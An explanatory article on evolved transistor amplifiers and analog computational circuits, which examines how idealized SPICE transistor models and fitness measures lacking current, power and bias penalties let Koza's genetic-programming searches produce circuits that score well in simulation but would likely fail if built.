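# Evolved transistor amplifiers and computational circuits: idealized device models and missing limits on bias and power

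## What an amplifier needs from its transistors, and what a simulator leaves out

Evolutionary circuit design is the design of electronic circuits by a computer search modelled on natural selection. The search produces a large batch of candidate circuits, a simulator calculates how each one would behave, and the better candidates become the parents of the next batch. From 1996, researchers used the method to design transistor amplifiers and computational circuits, which are analog circuits whose output voltage is a mathematical function of the input, such as its square root. Many of the resulting circuits met the researchers' targets, but they might not have worked if built, because the search often penalized current draw and heat little or not at all, and the simulated transistors often lacked limits that real ones have.

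Judging such a circuit takes some knowledge of how an amplifier works and of what exactly a simulator calculates.

### Gain, operating point and heat

A transistor has three main terminals, and the voltage at one of them controls the current between the other two. In a bipolar transistor, the base controls the current between collector and emitter. In a MOS transistor, the kind used in most modern chips, the gate controls the current between drain and source. To make an amplifier, a designer puts a load, in the simplest case a resistor, in the path of the controlled current. A small change in voltage at the base then changes the current, which produces a much larger change in voltage across the load. The extra energy comes from the power supply, and the transistor controls its flow.

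Gain is the size of the output change divided by that of the input change. Engineers usually state it in decibels, which for voltages means 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A gain of 10 is 20 dB, a gain of 1,000 is 60 dB, and each additional 6 dB roughly doubles the output.

A transistor passes current in only one direction, and it passes hardly any below a certain control voltage, but a sound signal swings both ways. The designer therefore arranges for a steady current to flow when there is no signal, and the signal pushes that current up and down. The steady voltages and currents in the circuit make up its operating point. The most important of these here is the output bias, which is the steady output voltage when the input is zero. On a 15 V supply, an output that rests near 7 V can move about 7 V in either direction, but one that rests at 14.9 V can rise only 0.1 V, so the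 tops of any larger signal are flattened.

The steady current also draws power from the supply, even when the amplifier has no signal to amplify. Each transistor turns some of this power into heat, and will fail if it gets too hot. The rate at which it does so, called its power dissipation, is the current through the transistor multiplied by the voltage across it.

### The bipolar law and the MOS law

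For a bipolar transistor in its amplifying region, the collector current follows an exponential law:

$$I_C = I_S \, e^{V_{BE}/V_T}\left(1 + \frac{V_{CE}}{V_A}\right)$$

Here V_BE is the voltage from base to emitter, V_CE is the voltage from collector to emitter, and I_S is a constant of the particular device. V_T is the thermal voltage, which depends only on temperature and is about 25.85 mV at 300 K. Raising V_BE by about 60 mV multiplies the current by ten, so a small error in the base voltage moves the operating point a long way.

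V_A, in the bracket at the end, is the Early voltage. Dawson (2010), in *Recitation 12*, a class handout from MIT, derives it from the physics of the base, the thin layer in the middle of the device. Raising the collector voltage makes the base thinner, so the charge across it falls off more steeply and more current flows. A real transistor is therefore an imperfect current source that behaves as if it had a resistance of V_A/I_C across its output. Dawson gives 25 to 250 V as typical Early voltages, which at 1 mA means a resistance between 25 kΩ and 250 kΩ.

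The MOS transistor follows a square law instead:

$$I_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu C_{ox}\,\frac{W}{L}\,(V_{GS}-V_t)^2\left(1 + \frac{V_{DS}}{V_A}\right)$$

W and L are the width and length of the channel under the gate, which the designer chooses. The factor μC_ox belongs to the manufacturing process, and V_t is the threshold voltage at which the channel forms. The law holds only in saturation, the region in which a MOS transistor acts as a controlled current source and amplifies well. To stay there, the voltage from drain to source must exceed the overdrive, V_GS − V_t, for which Oxford University Press' *Comparison of the MOSFET and the BJT*, a textbook appendix, gives 0.1 to 0.3 V as the usual range. (For bipolar transistors engineers use the word "saturation" for nearly the opposite condition, which has confused generations of students.)

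The same appendix compares the two laws at 100 µA. A modern bipolar transistor needs 0.76 V at its base, and a MOS transistor ten times as wide as it is long needs 0.73 V at its gate. The voltages are close, but the slopes of the two laws at that point are very different. A change of only 207 mV at the base varies the bipolar transistor's current by a factor of about 4,000. To cover the same range with a MOS transistor, the designer has to vary its shape as well as its gate voltage.

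### How a search grows and scores a circuit

Much of the work in this field used genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over programs. Here, each program is a list of instructions for building a circuit. Every run starts from the same small circuit, typically a signal source, a load, some connection to the supply and a wire or two that the program may alter. One instruction might replace a wire with a transistor, and another might add a resistor and set its value. The circuit is complete after the last instruction.

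SPICE, the standard circuit simulator, takes the parts list and a device model for each kind of transistor and solves for the voltages and currents. The device model is a fuller form of the equations above, plus a set of parameter values. SPICE first finds the operating point. It can then sweep the input voltage slowly, step through time, or run an AC analysis, which replaces every transistor with a straight-line approximation around the operating point and calculates gain against frequency.

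AC analysis can be misleading as the only test of an amplifier. Users commonly set the input to 1 V so that the output voltage is numerically equal to the gain. For an amplifier with 60 dB of gain, SPICE will then print an output of 1,000 V, even if the supply is 15 V. This is normal for a small-signal analysis, but the gain figure doesn't show how far the output can actually swing. A search that scores circuits only on that figure therefore doesn't select for keeping the output bias away from the supply rail.

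In the last step, the search program computes a number from the simulation, called the fitness measure, and uses it to decide which circuits to breed from. In most of the work described here, a lower number is better. It might be the total difference between the actual and wanted output voltages over a set of test inputs. Circuits that SPICE fails to solve get a very bad score. The search then recombines and alters the programs that produced the better circuits, and the cycle starts again.

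In the Heidelberg thesis *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) says one attraction of evolutionary algorithms is that they need no prior knowledge of the problem. That is true, but it also causes trouble, because the search lacks knowledge that a human designer takes for granted. A designer asked for 60 dB of gain knows that the amplifier shouldn't draw five amperes. In an evolutionary search, any limits that keep a circuit sensible have to be in the fitness measure, the device models or the rules for constructing circuits.

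### What the default transistor lacks

SPICE3, the Berkeley version of SPICE from which many later simulators descend, has 41 parameters for a bipolar transistor and uses a built-in value for any that the user omits. A transistor that relies on these built-in values has a default model. Many of the values are zero or infinity, which turns off the corresponding physical effects.

| Effect in a real device | SPICE3 parameter | Built-in value | Result in simulation |
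|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar: collector voltage affects current | VAF (Early voltage) | infinite | perfect current source |
| Bipolar: current gain falls at high current | IKF | infinite | current gain of 100 at any current |
| Bipolar: base leakage at low current | ISE | 0 | no loss of current gain at small currents |
| Bipolar: resistance of base, emitter, collector | RB, RE, RC | 0 | no voltage lost inside the device |
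| Bipolar: stored charge | CJE, CJC, CJS, TF, TR | 0 | no speed limit from the transistor |
| Diode: reverse breakdown | BV | infinite | blocks any reverse voltage |
| MOS: drain voltage affects current | LAMBDA | 0 | perfect current source |
| MOS: resistance of drain and source | RD, RS | 0 | no voltage lost inside the device |
| MOS: junction and overlap capacitance | CBD, CBS, CGSO, CGDO, CGBO | 0 | no speed limit from these parts |

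SPICE3 includes the capacitance of a MOS transistor's gate itself only if the user specifies the thickness of the oxide under the gate, so a MOS transistor left entirely at its defaults has no capacitance at all. Users can set a breakdown voltage for a diode, but the bipolar transistor model has no parameter for breakdown. A simulated bipolar transistor will therefore withstand 40 V or 4,000 V, whatever values the user supplies.

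According to *BJT Models* (1998), a chapter of the manual for the simulator HSPICE, the full Gummel-Poon model of a bipolar transistor reduces to the older and simpler Ebers-Moll model when four parameters are omitted: the forward and reverse Early voltages, and the two currents at which current gain begins to fall. Altair's documentation still lists an infinite forward Early voltage as the default.

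The simulator is working as intended when it leaves these effects out. York, in the teaching slides *Modeling BJTs in Multisim*, tells students to set the current gain and the Early voltage and leave the other parameters at their defaults, which is sensible for a class exercise. A person who works with a simple model remembers roughly where it stops being accurate. The defaults become dangerous when an automated search tries an enormous number of circuits and keeps the highest scorers, because a circuit that works only because an effect is missing may well be among them.

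### How much gain one transistor can have

The Early voltage shows this most clearly, because the calculation takes only a few lines.

When a bipolar transistor has a plain resistor as its load, the gain is the transistor's transconductance times the load resistance R. The transconductance is the slope of the exponential law, I_C/V_T, so the gain is I_C·R/V_T. A larger resistor cannot raise the gain indefinitely, because the steady current also flows through it and the voltage drop, I_C·R, cannot exceed the supply voltage. The gain therefore cannot exceed the supply voltage divided by V_T, which is 580, or 55 dB, on a 15 V supply. Dawson points out to his students that a gain of 1,000 from such a stage would need a supply of at least 25 V, yet ordinary operational amplifiers reach a million in two stages on much less.

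They manage it by replacing the resistor with a current source, which supplies the steady current without needing a large voltage across it. If the current source is ideal, the only resistance left at the output is the transistor's own, V_A/I_C. The gain becomes

$$\frac{I_C}{V_T}\times\frac{V_A}{I_C} = \frac{V_A}{V_T}$$

This quantity, which Oxford University Press calls the intrinsic gain, is the most gain a single transistor can provide. York's slides include an example parameter set for an NPN transistor with an Early voltage of 74.03 V. The set has no part number, but its values appear to be those of Q2N3904, the library model of a very common small transistor. Dividing 74 V by 25.85 mV gives a gain of about 2,860, or 69 dB. In the default model, V_A is infinite, so the model sets no limit on the gain.

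The default model is even further from reality for MOS transistors. Their intrinsic gain is twice the Early voltage divided by the overdrive, and short-channel transistors have low Early voltages. In the textbook's typical figures for a 0.18 µm process, a transistor of minimum length has an Early voltage of 0.9 V. At an overdrive of 0.2 V, its intrinsic gain is 9, or 19 dB. A default MOS transistor in its place again has no limit on its intrinsic gain.

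The current cancelled out of the bipolar result, so an ideal stage of this kind has 69 dB of gain at either a microampere or an ampere. A fitness measure that contains only gain scores the two equally. Once the amplifier has to drive a load, that measure favors the higher current. Suppose the load is 1 kΩ, with V_A at 74 V and the other parameters at their defaults. The gain is about 38, or 32 dB, at 1 mA and about 1,650, or 64 dB, at 100 mA, so using a hundred times the current raises the score by 32 dB. A fitted model would take a few decibels off the second figure because it includes the weakening of the transistor at high currents, but the gain would still be higher at 100 mA.

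### What the real part can stand

onsemi's *General Purpose Transistors* (2021), the data sheet for the 2N3904, gives the limits that apply to that 100 mA. The transistor can take 40 V between collector and emitter, a continuous collector current of 200 mA, and a total dissipation of 625 mW in air at 25 °C. The dissipation limit drops by 5 mW for every degree above that. The inside of the part may not exceed 150 °C, and each watt dissipated raises it 200 °C above the surrounding air. At 0.625 W the rise is 125 °C, which takes the inside from 25 °C to its limit. In another data sheet for the same transistor, ON Semiconductor, as onsemi was previously called, notes that these are steady-state limits, so they don't apply directly to short pulses.

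The transistor cannot run at its maximum voltage and maximum current at the same time. Forty volts at 200 mA would be 8 W, nearly thirteen times what the package can dissipate. Even 10 V at 100 mA, which is within both limits, produces 1 W and would heat the transistor toward 225 °C. onsemi warns that exceeding the maximum ratings may damage the part, and that nobody should assume it still works.

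SPICE has no equivalent of this. York's parameter set includes an Early voltage, base and collector resistances, capacitances and a current at which the gain starts to fall, so it describes a transistor far better than the defaults do. It has no maximum voltage, current or power, because the model has no parameters for them. SPICE3 also runs the whole circuit at 27 °C unless the user chooses another temperature, however many watts a device dissipates. The simulated transistor at 1 W therefore stays at 27 °C and keeps amplifying without ever burning out.

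### An unpriced quantity and an invalid model

An evolved amplifier can therefore go wrong in two ways, which people often run together as "the simulation was unrealistic".

In some cases the simulation is accurate, but the fitness measure ignores one of its results. SPICE correctly reports that an amplifier draws 100 mA, for example, but the fitness measure has no term for current. A better transistor model wouldn't help. The fitness measure needs a penalty that grows with the supply current, or a hard limit that disqualifies any circuit exceeding it. Designers who automate their own work routinely take current into account. Murmann's *Practical Aspects of Script-Based Analog Design Using Precomputed Lookup Tables* (2024) describes a script that takes a grid of two-stage amplifier designs meeting the specification, calculates the total current of each, and picks the one that draws the least.

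In the other case, the simulator's numbers are false. SPICE reports 120 dB of gain for a stage whose real counterpart would have 69 dB, because the model's Early voltage was infinite. Penalizing current doesn't help, because the circuit will show the same impossible gain at a microampere, where the penalty is tiny, and the search will favor it just as much. Trent McConaghy and Georges Gielen, two critics from inside the field, later used the word "cheats" for designs that measure well but prove useless on inspection. Preventing this error requires a device model that is accurate wherever the circuit operates, such as a process model, which a chip manufacturer fits to its own transistors. Even process models need checking, and Murmann recommends extracting a transistor's noise factor from the manufacturer's model before relying on it. The factor should be between 1 and 2 in the latest short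 devices, but faulty models can show physically impossible values such as 0.2.

A more drastic fix is to drop the simulator. Trefzer evolved circuits on a real chip with 256 configurable transistor cells. Every measurement comes from the chip itself, so a successful circuit is bound to work on at least that chip. This doesn't add any penalty for using resources, though, so an evolved circuit can still waste whatever current the chip can deliver.

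The overheated 2N3904 has both faults, which is probably why people confuse them. SPICE correctly calculates its dissipation as 1 W, but the fitness measure doesn't include it. SPICE then gets the transistor's behaviour wrong because it simulates the device at 27 °C when it should be at 225 °C. Adding a limit of 625 mW per transistor to the fitness measure deals with most of both problems in this case. The model remains as crude as before, but the limit keeps the search away from circuits where the missing heat matters most. It would not correct the errors caused by an infinite Early voltage.

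## 1996 and 1997: amplifiers evolved for gain, with almost no price on bias

In 1996, John Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane began using genetic programming to design transistor amplifiers. Koza, a Stanford computer scientist, had written a 1992 book on the method. Other researchers had already evolved amplifiers by computer. Kruiskamp and Leenaerts, for instance, had applied a genetic algorithm to CMOS operational amplifiers a year earlier. Koza's group wanted a more general method that would find both the topology of a circuit (which parts it has and how they connect) and the value of every part from a short statement of what the circuit should do.

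The group published two amplifiers, one with a gain of 60 dB and one with 96 dB. *Evolution of a Low-Distortion, Low-Bias 60 Decibel Op Amp* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1996) covered the 60 dB problem in July, and *Evolution of a 60 Decibel op amp using genetic programming* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, 1996) returned to it in October. Three days before the October paper, the group presented *Design of a 96 Decibel operational amplifier and other problems* in Ashikaga, Japan, according to an announcement by Koza that Leitl (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *FYI*. Two more papers on the 96 dB circuit followed in the spring of 1997.

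### The starting circuit and the search

The starting circuit for these amplifiers included a feedback path from the output to the input. In the 96 dB problem, the circuit drove a 100-ohm load, which is heavy for an operational amplifier. Manufacturers usually specify an operational amplifier's gain with a load of 2,000 ohms or more.

The feedback matters for the results. In the textbook version of such a circuit, a resistor R_s joins the source to the amplifier's input, and a resistor R_f returns part of the output to the same point in opposition to the signal. The gain of the whole arrangement is then

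$$G = -\frac{kA}{1+k+A}, \qquad k = \frac{R_f}{R_s}$$

where A is the gain that the amplifier would have without feedback. If A is much larger than k, the gain stays close to k whatever A happens to be. With k at 1,000 and A at 100,000, for example, the gain is 990, and it falls only to 980 if A drops by half. An amplifier with gain to spare is therefore very linear, because the feedback corrects most of the curvature of its transistors. One with nothing to spare gets little help.

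*The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, a chapter Koza, Bennett and colleagues submitted in 1999, lists the instructions the search could use to build circuits from transistors, diodes, resistors and capacitors. One instruction inserted an NPN transistor with its collector connected directly to the positive supply, and others made similar connections to ground or the negative supply. Resistor values could range over ten orders of magnitude. These rules did not limit current.

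The search ran on a parallel computer with 64 PowerPC processors at 80 MHz. Each processor held 10,000 circuits, for a total population of 640,000, and in every generation it sent copies of some of its better circuits to its four neighbours. SPICE could not solve most of the random circuits in the first generation, and the program gave those a penalty of 100 million. After a few generations, SPICE could simulate most circuits. The best 60 dB amplifier in the chapter appeared in generation 109, after about 70 million circuits (counting generation 0), and the best 96 dB amplifier appeared in generation 86, after about 56 million.

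### Five voltages and four penalties

To score a circuit, SPICE ran a DC sweep, applying five steady input voltages from −10 mV to +10 mV and calculating the output for each. The five outputs of an ideal inverting amplifier would lie on a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the gain.

The program computed four penalties from the five outputs and added them up. One was the shortfall in gain, so a gain of 900 against a target of 1,000 would add 100 points. Another was the output bias multiplied by a weight. The other two measured how far the outputs departed from a straight line.

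A DC sweep is a better test than an AC analysis because it shows the output flattening when it reaches the supply voltage. But the measure had no term for supply current, power dissipation or frequency response. The full title of the July 1996 paper mentions "good frequency generalization" because the finished amplifier also worked on alternating signals, although the search used only steady voltages.

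### The 60 dB amplifier

The circuit from generation 109 is a decent amplifier on paper. Koza and colleagues report a gain of 60 dB and an output bias of 0.2 V from the DC sweep. A simulation over time with a 1,000 Hz signal gave a gain of 59.7 dB, a bias of 0.18 V and a total harmonic distortion of 0.17%. Harmonic distortion is the share of the output that the amplifier adds at multiples of the input frequency. The gain stayed within 3 dB of its full value up to 79,333 Hz.

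The circuit's fitness was 0.178. If the penalty was one point per missing unit of gain, as in the 96 dB problem, its gain in the sweep was within 0.02% of the target of 1,000. Such a close match would be expected if the amplifier had plenty of gain in reserve and feedback set the final gain. The low distortion fits the same explanation.

With gain and linearity nearly perfect, the bias penalty was no longer negligible. At a weight of 0.1, as in the 96 dB problem, 0.2 V of bias would account for 0.02 of the 0.178 points, or about a ninth, and a higher weight would increase that share. A circuit with the same gain and less bias would therefore have scored noticeably better.

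The sweep also limited the bias indirectly. At a gain of 1,000, an input of ±10 mV requires an output of ±10 V. With the ±15 V supplies usual for operational amplifiers, an output that rested above 5 V would reach the positive supply voltage before the end of the sweep. The circuit would then lose points for gain and linearity as well as for bias, and the gain and linearity penalties are much heavier.

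### 96 dB and the price of a volt

For the larger amplifier, the group set a target gain of 1,000,000 (120 dB), and the search fell well short of it. The best circuit had a gain of 96.2 dB, given as "64,860-to-1" in the abstract of *Evolution Using Genetic Programming of a Low-Distortion 96 Decibel Operational Amplifier* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 1997). The circuit's output bias was 7.44 V, its distortion 7.07% and its bandwidth about 1,078 Hz. Its fitness was 938,427.

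| Penalty | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain shortfall | 1,000,000 − 64,860 | 935,140 |
| Output bias | 0.1 × 7.44 | 0.744 |
| Non-linearity, both penalties | what remains of the total | about 3,286 |
| Total | | 938,427 |

The measure included bias but gave it very little weight. A mutation that removed all 7.44 V of bias and changed nothing else would have improved the circuit's score by 0.744 points, about as much as raising its amplification from 64,860 to 64,861, or one ten-thousandth of a decibel. For a volt of bias to count as much as one decibel of gain at this level, the weight would have had to be about 7,900, which is 79,000 times the weight that the group used.

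The formula was reasonable for a target gain the search could reach. With a 60 dB target, the gain penalty shrank almost to zero, so the bias penalty began to matter. With a 120 dB target, the gain penalty never fell below 935,000, so the bias weight had almost no effect throughout the run.

Earlier in the same run, in generation 50, the best amplifier had 89.7 dB of gain, or about 30,500, and an output bias of 9.77 V. Over the next 36 generations, the gain penalty fell by about 34,000 points and the bias penalty by 0.23. Selection for low bias is very unlikely to have caused this small improvement in bias, because the bias penalty could have changed which of two circuits scored better only if their other penalties differed by a fraction of a point.

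A sweep of ±10 mV is hard to reconcile with this result. At a gain of 64,860, a 10 mV input would need a 649 V output, and a network of transistors, resistors and capacitors cannot hold a steady voltage beyond those its supplies provide. If the output had clipped at supplies of ±15 V, the slope across the sweep could not have exceeded 1,500, and the shortfall would have been at least 998,500 points, which is inconsistent with the actual score. The 96 dB run presumably used much smaller inputs, perhaps ±10 µV, which would suit a target of 1,000,000 just as ±10 mV suits a target of 1,000. With that sweep, the output would have moved only about 0.65 V either way and could have rested almost anywhere between the supplies without clipping, so the indirect limit on bias in the 60 dB problem would have disappeared too.

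### What 7.44 volts does at rest

The output bias matters more because the output drives a 100-ohm load. Even with no signal, 74 mA flows through the load, which turns 0.55 W into heat. The generation-50 circuit was worse, at 98 mA and 0.95 W. For comparison, the 741, a classic general-purpose operational amplifier, draws less than 3 mA in total at rest.

The 74 mA has to come from the positive supply through the amplifier, and the heat it produces there depends on the supply voltage. The text of the 1999 chapter mentions a positive and a negative supply without giving their voltages, but an output at 9.77 V requires a positive supply higher than that. If the positive supply was the usual 15 V, there is a 7.56 V drop between it and the output, and the load current dissipates another 0.56 W in the transistors.

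If one real 2N3904 carried the whole load current, it would be just within its 625 mW limit in a room at 25 °C, with its junction at about 137 °C. In an enclosure at 40 °C, the limit drops to 550 mW, and the transistor would exceed it. The load current alone therefore does not rule out the design, though nobody would choose to run a small plastic transistor so close to its limit.

The published performance figures determine the load current, and therefore a minimum supply current, but the current in each transistor depends on the netlist, the full list of parts and connections. Several transistors might share the 74 mA, and others might carry far more than that directly from the positive supply to the negative one, bypassing the load. Anyone with the netlist could check this in a minute, because SPICE prints the current and voltage of every transistor at the operating point.

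A heavier weight on bias would have been only a partial fix, because low output bias limits the current in the load but not the current that bypasses it. An amplifier's output can rest at exactly 0 V, with a bias penalty of zero, while two of its transistors pass an ampere from one supply to the other. Limiting that current requires a term for supply current or power dissipation.

The scoring may even have favored a high resting voltage. Suppose the last transistor works as an ordinary gain stage, with the 100-ohm load in its collector path. Its gain is then the steady voltage across the load divided by the thermal voltage. At 7.44 V the gain is 288, or 49 dB. At 0.1 V, which means 1 mA in the load, it is about 4, or 12 dB. The transistor's internal resistances would somewhat reduce the gain at 7.44 V, but each extra volt of bias in such a stage would still add thousands of points of gain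 and only a tenth of a point in bias penalty. The netlist would show whether the evolved circuit had a stage like this.

### These were not default transistors

Koza and colleagues state that they used the Q2N3904 model for NPN transistors and the Q2N3906 model for PNP transistors, in the amplifier as well as in two other problems, a square root circuit and a robot controller. These are library models of two common small transistors, so the common complaint that evolved circuits rely on default models is wrong for this work. The Early voltage of Q2N3904 appears to be the 74 V in York's slides. Whether researchers used default models needs to be checked paper by paper.

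With an Early voltage of 74 V, one transistor can provide up to 69 dB of gain, so 96 dB is well within reach of two stages, even without an infinite Early voltage. The bandwidths also look realistic. The product of gain and bandwidth is 79 MHz for the 60 dB amplifier and 70 MHz for the 96 dB amplifier. Engineers expect similar products from amplifiers built with similar transistors, because bandwidth normally falls in proportion as gain rises. This agreement doesn't prove that the transistor models set the limit, because the search could also add capacitors. The distortion of 7.07% makes sense too, because an amplifier far below its target has no spare gain for feedback to use to reduce it.

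After the runs, the group simulated each finished circuit again with a commercial program from MicroSim. This check could expose a bug in the group's modified copy of SPICE, but not an effect that both simulators leave out, such as breakdown or self-heating.

Both simulators also treat all transistors of one type as identical and keep them at the same temperature unless the user arranges otherwise, which matters a great deal at this gain. Dividing the output bias by the gain gives the equivalent error at the input. For the 96 dB amplifier, 7.44 V divided by 64,860 is 115 µV, less than the 200 µV of the 60 dB amplifier. By this standard, which engineers commonly apply to operational amplifiers, the 96 dB amplifier is better balanced despite its large output bias.

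That is a fair point in its favor, but the balance exists only in simulation. Two real 2N3904s from the same bag can easily differ by a millivolt or more in the base voltage they need for a given current, and that voltage falls by about 2 mV per degree of warming. The evolved circuit has to stay balanced at an overall gain of 64,860, where a 1 mV error at the input becomes 65 V at the output, so the real output would go to one of the supplies and stay there. Designers of real high-gain amplifiers put matched transistors side by side on one chip, and users then add feedback that reduces the overall gain to perhaps 10 or 100.

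### What the group set out to show

The group's stated aim was to show that a computer could find a working topology and a complete set of part values from very little information. In the abstract of *Design of a high-gain operational amplifier and other circuits*, Koza, Andre and colleagues (1997) say they demonstrate that genetic programming can evolve the design of a high-gain operational amplifier, including both its topology and its part values. In 1996 they had written that the user must supply the parts bin and a fitness measure for the amplifier's main operating characteristics.

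The work succeeded on those terms. Nobody gave the program a definition of a gain stage or the rule that a transistor needs a steady current before it can amplify. It started from a few fixed parts and some wires and reached a simulated gain of 64,860, using fitted models of commercially available parts. The 1999 chapter makes a similar argument about filters, where the search rediscovered well-known ladder circuits without being given the mathematics engineers use to design them. Extra terms for current, heat and temperature would have made the demonstration less striking, because each one is engineering knowledge that a person has to supply.

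The larger claims are less well supported. The 96 dB paper of 1996 lists the amplifier among problems on which an evolved program is competitive with human performance. But the amplifier has 7.07% distortion and its output rests at 7.44 V across a 100-ohm load, so an engineer who submitted it would have to redo the design. The titles describe the 60 dB circuit as "low-distortion, low-bias" and the 96 dB circuit as only "low-distortion". They rightly omit "low-bias" for the second circuit, but its distortion is hardly low either.

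The same 1996 paper describes genetic programming as a technique in which "What You Want Is What You Get". For this amplifier the group got what their measure rewarded, which was gain, almost regardless of bias. Presumably they also wanted an output near zero, since they included a term for it, but a weight of 0.1 was too small against a target of a million. They could have added a penalty for current to the score with almost no extra computing time, because SPICE already solves for the current from each supply at every point of a DC sweep. Koza himself later commented on how much current such circuits draw.

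## 1997 to 2003: circuits that compute square roots, cubes and logarithms

Koza's group evolved computational circuits alongside its amplifiers, with much the same construction rules. An amplifier's output should vary linearly with its input, and feedback can correct most of the curvature its transistors introduce. A computational circuit's output has to follow a specific curve, which the circuit usually derives from the transistor's own curve. The simulator's transistor model therefore matters even more for these circuits than for amplifiers.

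Streeter, Keane and Koza (2002), in *Iterative Refinement of Computational Circuits using Genetic Programming*, write that analog circuits can compute faster than digital hardware, and that computing a single function may not justify an analog-to-digital converter, a processor and a digital-to-analog converter. They add that a good design usually exploits a physical property of its components that suits the function, so each new function tends to need a new idea. Engineers have patented dozens of these circuits, according to the web page *Genetic Programming is an Automated Invention Machine*.

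### A logarithm from one transistor

The logarithm is the easiest case, because a bipolar transistor already contains one. Leaving out the Early voltage, the exponential law for the collector current can be turned round to give the base voltage:

$$V_{BE} = V_T \ln\frac{I_C}{I_S}$$

The trade site Analog IC Tips describes the usual way to use this, which is to put a diode or transistor junction in the feedback loop of an operational amplifier. The input voltage drives a current V_in/R through a resistor, the amplifier forces that current through the transistor, and the output is

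$$V_{out} = -V_T \ln\frac{V_{in}}{R\,I_S}$$

At 300 K, every tenfold increase in the input moves the output by 59.5 mV.

Temperature affects this formula through both V_T and I_S. V_T is proportional to absolute temperature, so 10 degrees of warming raises the 59.5 mV to 61.5 mV. I_S varies from transistor to transistor and rises much faster with temperature. Together these changes lower the base voltage by about 2 mV per degree, the same drift that upsets high-gain amplifiers. After 10 degrees the output is 20 mV off, and the 300 K formula would give an input less than half the true value.

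### A square root that cancels its own temperature

Designers can get rid of most of this dependence by setting transistors against each other. Take four transistors and connect their base-emitter junctions in a loop, so that the voltages of two of them must add up to the voltages of the other two. Each voltage is a logarithm of a current, and adding logarithms multiplies the currents. If all four transistors are at the same temperature, V_T divides out:

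$$\frac{I_1 I_2}{I_{S1} I_{S2}} = \frac{I_3 I_4}{I_{S3} I_{S4}}$$

Now let I_1 be the input and I_2 a fixed reference current, and send the same output current through transistors 3 and 4. Then

$$I_{out} = \sqrt{I_{in} I_{ref}}\;\sqrt{\frac{I_{S3} I_{S4}}{I_{S1} I_{S2}}}$$

For identical transistors, the second square root is 1, and it stays at 1 when they warm up together. This design, called a translinear circuit, works well on a chip, where the four transistors are side by side.

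With four separate transistors, the cancellation is only as good as the match between them. The output is wrong by 2% if one transistor needs 1 mV more at its base than the others, and by about 4% if one is a degree warmer.

A finite Early voltage causes a further error. In the Q2N3904 model it is 74 V, and moving one collector from 0.7 V to 10.7 V above its emitter changes the output by 6.5%. The default model has an infinite Early voltage, which makes this error zero, so a search that used default transistors could leave the collectors at any voltage.

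### Twenty-one test voltages

Koza and colleagues describe one evolved computational circuit in their 1999 chapter. To score it, the program ran a SPICE DC sweep over 21 equally spaced inputs from −250 mV to +250 mV and summed the weighted errors in the output voltage. The best circuit appeared in generation 60, after about 39 million candidates. It had 36 transistors, two diodes, 12 resistors and no capacitors, although the search allowed them. The diodes were transistors with base and collector joined, so the circuit contained 38 devices that follow the exponential law. A hand-designed square root loop has four such devices, although it also needs circuitry to convert voltages to currents and back.

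The chapter's description of this as a square root circuit is probably a mistake. Ten of the 21 test inputs are negative, and negative numbers have no real square root. The input range would suit a cube root circuit, since every real number has a real cube root.

The circuit's fitness was 1.68. If this was calculated as in the group's filter problems, with errors in volts and a weight of 1 for acceptable points and 10 for the others, the average error was between 8 and 80 mV. The correct cube root has an average magnitude of 472 mV over this input range. The chapter describes the outputs as "almost exactly the required values", which is consistent with an error near 8 mV.

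However, the test voltages leave a large gap next to zero, where a cube root is infinitely steep. Between an input of 0 and the next test voltage, 25 mV, the output should climb to 292 mV, and it should already reach 100 mV at an input of 1 mV. The score didn't include any inputs between 0 and 25 mV, so a circuit could do almost anything in that range without affecting its score. The score also had no term for temperature, supply current or the current in any transistor.

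### From sweeps to ramps

A DC sweep has another weakness, which the group addressed first. SPICE solves for steady voltages that satisfy the circuit's equations, but it doesn't check that a real circuit would settle at them. A circuit with feedback may oscillate instead, or it may have two resting states for the same input, and SPICE may happen to find the correct one. Mydlowec and Koza (2000), in *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP*, point out that sweeps are much quicker than simulations over time but don't necessarily lead to circuits that compute correctly over time. They used several time-domain simulations to evolve squaring, square root and multiplier circuits, and a lag circuit from control engineering.

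Streeter and colleagues tested each circuit with two input ramps. One rose from 0 to 1 V in a second, and the other fell from 1 V to 0 over 100 seconds. SPICE calculated 100 time steps for each. Errors within 1% of the target counted at their actual size, and larger errors counted tenfold. To score well, a circuit had to produce the same output for a given input voltage whether the input was rising or falling, and at both rates.

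This is a good way to detect circuits that latch or retain earlier states, but it hardly tests speed, which is one of the main reasons for computing with analog circuits. The faster ramp changes at only 1 V per second, so a capacitance of 10 pF, roughly that of a small transistor, draws only 10 pA. A circuit could therefore follow both ramps accurately and still be far too slow for signal processing.

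The load and signal source were also very easy to work with. These circuits drove a load of 1 gigaohm, which draws one nanoampere at 1 V, whereas the evolved amplifier of 1996 had to drive 100 ohms. The signal source had a resistance of one millionth of an ohm, so a circuit could draw 10 A from it and lower the input voltage by only 10 µV. The supplies were +15 V and −15 V, and the score depended only on output error.

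The published figures for these circuits, unlike those for the 96 dB amplifier, don't even set a useful minimum for the supply current. A circuit that draws a microampere and one that draws several amperes could have the same table of errors.

Sapargaliyev later used another kind of evolutionary search to evolve circuits that compute squares, cubes, square roots and cube roots. In *Automatic Design of Analogue Circuits* (2011), he trades accuracy against circuit size. This saves parts but can't replace a penalty on current, because a single 10-ohm resistor from a 15 V supply to ground counts as one part and draws 1.5 A.

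### Correcting the corrections

The new idea in the 2002 paper, which used the ramps only as a test, was to evolve a circuit, work out the curve of its remaining error, and run the search again with that curve as the target. Adding the two circuits' outputs gives a better approximation, which leaves a smaller error to correct in another round. For the square, square root and cube, Streeter and colleagues stopped when a round improved accuracy by 5% or less. All the transistors were again Q2N3904s and Q2N3906s.

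| Function | Average error at the start | Average error after the last round | Gain from the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 46.84 mV | 5.56 mV | 0.27 mV |
| Square root | 11.84 mV | 3.40 mV | 0.05 mV |
| Cube | 22.31 mV | 17.06 mV | 0.45 mV |
| Patented cubic circuit | 7.13 mV | 0.92 mV | 0.06 mV |

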